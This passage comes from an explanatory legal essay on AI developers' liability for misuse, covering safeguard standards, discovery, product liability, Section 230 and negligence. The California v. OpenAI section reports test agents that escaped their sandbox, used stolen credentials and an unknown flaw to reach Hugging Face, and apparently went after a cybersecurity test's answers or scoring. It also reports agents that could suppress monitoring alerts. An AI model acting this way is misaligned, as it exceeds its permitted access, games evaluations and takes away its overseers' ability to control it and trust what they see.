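FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026 and based on defences that developers already use, could help a court distinguish established defences from new research. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a model that falls short of the standard can be broken with techniques that other companies' models already resist. Falling short would be good evidence of carelessness, because the developer could not easily claim that the missing defence was unknown or impractical.

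Meeting the standard would be weaker evidence of care. FAR.AI calls it a floor and doesn't certify models that meet it. The first version covers a basic set of popular jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them, so a model could meet it and still be vulnerable to a more original attack. The standard is also a poor guide to how much care a company took to prevent deepfakes or fraud, which FAR.AI's comparison didn't cover.

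A defendant could also point out that FAR.AI has no power to make rules, and argue that it would be unfair to judge a model released in 2025 by a standard from 2026. A small company may not be able to afford the same safeguards as a large one. And someone who releases open weights can't run filters on other people's computers, although a court might then ask whether it was reasonable to release the weights.

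Causation would still be hard to prove even if a model clearly fell short of the standard. A defendant could argue that better safeguards would have changed nothing, because the attacker would have got the same help from another company's model. That defence should become less convincing as more companies meet the standard.

### How the record becomes evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. Halden would probably have to hand over its test results, the record of its launch decision and the messages between its two managers. A judge can keep trade secrets and users' data from the public while letting the other side's lawyers and experts see them.

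Once a company expects a lawsuit, it also has to stop routine deletion of anything relevant. Halden would have to suspend its 30-day rule for the relevant conversations. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

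State investigators can require a company to provide evidence before they sue anyone. Alabama, for instance, subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence about its oversight and safeguards (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

A company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice, which attorney-client privilege protects. A related rule protects material the company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. Halden could withhold a memo in which its lawyer assesses the risk of a lawsuit, but not the fact that 74 of 200 disguised requests worked in March.

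Companies sometimes have a lawyer commission an investigation so that privilege will cover the report, but this often fails. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had been involved in commissioning the report, but the court ruled that the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. Ordinary red-teaming is even less likely to qualify, since developers do it to improve the product. A company also can't normally use the favourable part of a privileged report as proof of care and keep the rest secret.

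Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, however, a victim can't use a measure that the company took after an injury to prove negligence or a product defect. Otherwise, a company might leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would look like an admission of fault. The woman in Lisbon therefore couldn't use Halden's lowering of the threshold again on June 12 to prove negligence.

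The rule has limits. She could mention the change if Halden claimed that a lower threshold was impossible. Someone injured on June 20 could also mention it, because the change came before that injury. Many courts apply the rule only to the repair and not to the investigation before it, so the jury would probably still hear that the old setting would have blocked her picture. State rules vary, and California doesn't apply its version to strict product liability claims.

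### Would a company be safer if it didn't look?

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, OpenAI defended itself by arguing that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including tests related to users' mental health, and that the company had taken reasonable steps before and after release. Ramakrishnan looked for AI developers who had argued in their defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, which would be hard to prove without records.

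The same records can show that the company knew about the danger. That helps a victim prove the harm was foreseeable and may lead to punitive damages, which courts award to punish defendants who acted outrageously or with reckless indifference to others. Ramakrishnan therefore worries that the threat of lawsuits will discourage companies from investigating risks and disclosing what they find.

A hypothetical example shows when that worry is justified. Suppose a disaster would cause $500 million of harm, and $2 million of testing and repairs would reduce its chance from 2% to 1%. Suppose also that the company considers only its own costs and assumes it would lose any lawsuit. A jury that wanted to punish the company would raise the award to $1.2 billion.

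| What the company does | What the jury does after a disaster | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | Awards compensation only | 2% × $500 million = $10 million |
| Tests and repairs | Awards compensation only | $2 million + 1% × $500 million = $7 million |
| Tests and repairs | Also punishes the company for the remaining risk it knew about | $2 million + 1% × $1.2 billion = $14 million |
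| Doesn't test | Also punishes the company for not looking | 2% × $1.2 billion = $24 million |

This company has reason to avoid testing only if it expects juries to punish a known risk more harshly than deliberate ignorance. A jury would have little reason to do so if the company fixed the problems it found and could explain why it accepted the remaining risks. The record is much more dangerous for a company that finds a serious problem and ignores it.

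The main reply to the worry is that not testing is itself evidence of carelessness. Negligence depends on what a company should have known as well as what it knew. If $2 million of testing would prevent $5 million of expected harm, a company that skips it fails Hand's test whatever its managers knew. Several developers now publish red-team results for each major model, so a company that did no red-teaming would also have to explain why it ignored common practice.

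This reply is right about liability, but companies still have some incentive not to look for dangers. Punitive damages usually require more than ordinary carelessness, so a company that never considered a danger may pay less than one that wrote it down. The victim also has to prove what the missing test would have found. Outsiders can sometimes supply that evidence by attacking the public product, as FAR.AI did, but not once the company has withdrawn the version that caused the harm.

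Ramakrishnan also thinks AI companies have more reason to avoid testing than makers of cars or chemicals, whose regulators can demand tests. This is less true in Europe now that the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most powerful models. In the United States, Texas offers a defence for violations found by testing, but this does little to reduce the incentive to avoid it.

### California v. OpenAI

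On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack, so it wasn't misuse. But the lawsuit may show how courts will compare a company's safety promises with its internal record, and courts could take the same approach to promises about misuse.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Agents based on the models escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR, which investigated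 independently, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta calls those assurances misleading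 and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

The dispute is partly about what OpenAI has disclosed. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two figures may use different definitions of an incident, but OpenAI will have to explain the difference. Attorney General Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

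Bonta claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the public shares. Unlike a negligence claim, neither claim requires the state to prove that a particular person was injured.

The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of money and profits it gained improperly, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting every user whom OpenAI misled could make them far higher. The order to change its practices would probably matter more to the company than a $400,000 penalty.

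OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising agents that act against its instructions or goals. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has also tightened its agents' internet access and introduced more isolated test environments and additional monitoring.

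The comparison with other labs is relevant because it suggests that the problem is hard to avoid. But a shared problem is a weak defence if a practical precaution was available, as it was in *The T.J. Hooper*. The comparison also doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI's assurances were untrue.

Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less, which would be risky because California's complaint is also about what OpenAI allegedly left out.

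### The eight state suits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds.

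They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Only some of these alleged harms involve misuse. They also allege that users can easily get around some of ChatGPT's guardrails, that whistleblowers had pointed out the dangers, and that OpenAI did too little testing between releases. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

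OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July attack. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that the current version is safer. Even if it is, they could argue that OpenAI's earlier claims misled people.

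A company can reduce this kind of risk by limiting what it promises. Anyone with the record can verify the statement "We tested 300 disguised requests in two languages, and five worked." If the company instead says "We have tested the tool thoroughly," others can dispute what "thoroughly" means and use every unresolved finding in the record as evidence against the claim. Virginia and Oregon make similar consumer-protection claims in their suits over Grok's images.

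Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. A federal judge later sent that case back to state court, which does not settle whether Florida is right (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on the merits of California's claims or those of the eight states.

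### Product liability

Product liability covers harm from defective products. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove a defect but not that anyone was careless, so a company can't avoid liability by showing that it tested well. In American cases about a product's design, strict liability often differs little from negligence, because many courts ask whether a safer design was practical. That is close to asking whether the company took reasonable care.

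US law is also unclear on whether AI counts as a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. A federal court in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager who died by suicide after using a companion chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

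Choi worries that product law treats a tool as finished once the company has released it, which would poorly suit services whose staff keep changing the model and its filters. Ramakrishnan adds that product law wouldn't cover harm from a model a company uses only internally. Hugging Face, for example, wasn't injured by anything OpenAI had sold.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It doesn't cover free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exclude some open-weight models.

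Under the directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but needn't prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The court considers how people will foreseeably use it, whether the maker still controls it and whether it meets the relevant cybersecurity requirements. A maker's liability isn't reduced because someone else's act contributed to the damage, which helps victims of misuse. They must still show that the tool was defective, and misuse alone doesn't prove that.

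The company's record still matters even though the court isn't deciding whether the company was careless. Once a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court must make the same presumption if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. This makes it harder for a company to benefit from having no records.

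In most cases, a company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to use for a well-known jailbreak because of public tests such as FAR.AI's.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and some loss of data. If Halden had released its tool after the new rules took effect, the woman in Lisbon might have a claim for psychological harm diagnosed by a doctor, but not for distress or humiliation alone. A victim of an AI-written fraud who lost only money would have no claim under the directive.

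### Does platform immunity cover what AI writes?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits that treat them as the publisher of someone else's content. Congress passed it in 1996, partly because of a New York decision against the online service Prodigy. The court had treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, in part because it moderated its message boards. Services that moderated therefore seemed to face more liability than those that didn't, which raised an early version of the worry that companies are safer if they don't look for problems.

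The stronger argument is that Section 230 immunity doesn't cover a chatbot's answers, because the law excludes content that the service helped to create or develop, even in part, and the chatbot composes them. The law's two main authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that they don't think it protects generative AI. AI providers could argue that the answers are other people's content, since the user supplies the prompt and the model learned from other people's writing. In 2024, Choi reported substantial doubts about the immunity and noted that a growing number of courts were also allowing claims about how online services are designed.

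How courts and regulators weigh that record may depend on where the misuse happens. A social network has a good claim to immunity from a negligence suit when someone uploads a deepfake they made elsewhere, because it is hosting a user's content. If Grok's own account makes and posts the picture, though, the company looks much more like its author.

If the immunity doesn't apply, AI providers also lose the protection that Congress gave to services that moderate. Their moderation records could then be used as evidence both that they tried to stop misuse and that they knew about it. Courts could reduce the risk to providers by treating an imperfect filter as better evidence of care than no filter, which is how negligence law should work.

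### Should negligence remain the main rule?

Choi favours negligence because it makes courts examine the people who design, test and maintain AI. Choi argues that rules focused on the technology let engineers distance themselves from the harm. Negligence is useful in misuse cases because a court can ask who knew about a jailbreak, who could have fixed it and why they didn't.

Developers don't agree on what good practice is, which makes the record hard to weigh. Choi observes that long efforts to define reasonable software development have failed and NIST's general framework for AI risk leaves the important thresholds to human judgment. Choi therefore suggests that courts might judge AI developers by customary care, as they do doctors. Under that standard, a doctor who follows an accepted minority school of treatment isn't negligent, even if most colleagues disagree.

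This would give developers room to try different methods, but it would also let the industry set its own standard, which Hand did not allow tug owners to do. A company with weak filters could claim to belong to a more permissive school. Choi replies that experts would have to explain the industry's customs in court, and that judges could still punish plainly unacceptable practices. These checks would probably miss a company that did a little testing, though they might catch one that did none.

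Ramakrishnan also defends negligence but wants courts to change it in two ways. The first would let people recover for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. The second would apply when a model clearly malfunctions, and would make its behaviour alone enough for a jury to consider whether the company was careless. In a stronger version, the company would have to prove that it had been careful.

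The first change would help victims of sexual deepfakes, who often have no negligence claim under current law. The second would save victims much of the cost of finding out what went wrong inside the company, but it fits cases where a model goes wrong on its own better than cases where it does what a criminal asks. If a model writes malware for someone who says he wants to rob a bank, a court could reasonably call that a malfunction, but a model that teaches programming to someone who later becomes a thief has worked as intended.

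One test Ramakrishnan considers for a malfunction is whether the model did something its developer specifically meant it not to do. This would be easy to apply, because a court could read the company's policies. But it could penalise a company for writing precise policies, so the other tests he considers, such as one based on society's clear expectations of safety, seem better.

The law professor Gabriel Weil would go further and make frontier developers strictly liable for some harms, however careful they had been. He argues that courts in negligence cases look for a precaution the developer should have taken, and that sometimes none exists because nobody yet knows how to prevent a model's harmful behaviour. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model can itself be negligent if the remaining risk is too great, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone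 to use.

Ramakrishnan's best argument about misuse is that strict liability would cover too much. A model that teaches programming well will help some thieves along with many honest people. If the developer had to pay for every theft the model aided, it might withdraw a service that does far more good than harm, because most of the benefit goes to others.

His argument about bankruptcy is less obvious. Suppose a company worth $5 billion could take a precaution that would cut the harm from a possible catastrophe from $50 billion to $20 billion. Under strict liability, the catastrophe would bankrupt the company either way, so it would gain nothing by paying for the precaution. Under negligence, taking the precaution might persuade a jury that the company had been careful, and so save it. The company has this incentive only if it expects courts to recognise good care, which is another reason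 to keep a clear record.

Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem of companies that choose not to look for dangers, either. Evidence that a company knew of a danger could still increase the damages it owes, and evidence that its model caused the harm would hurt its case more. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights. If it runs the model itself, its logs may later prove that an attacker used it, whereas releasing the weights may leave no such proof. Under either strict liability or negligence, the developer has some reason to choose the option that leaves less evidence, but under negligence it also has to worry that a jury will find that choice careless.

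Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits alone are not enough. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check, before anyone is harmed, that developers are investigating and reducing risks. A company would then have less to gain from ignorance, because someone else could require it to test. He accepts that regulators may lack expertise or become too close to the industry, so he would keep negligence suits as a backstop.
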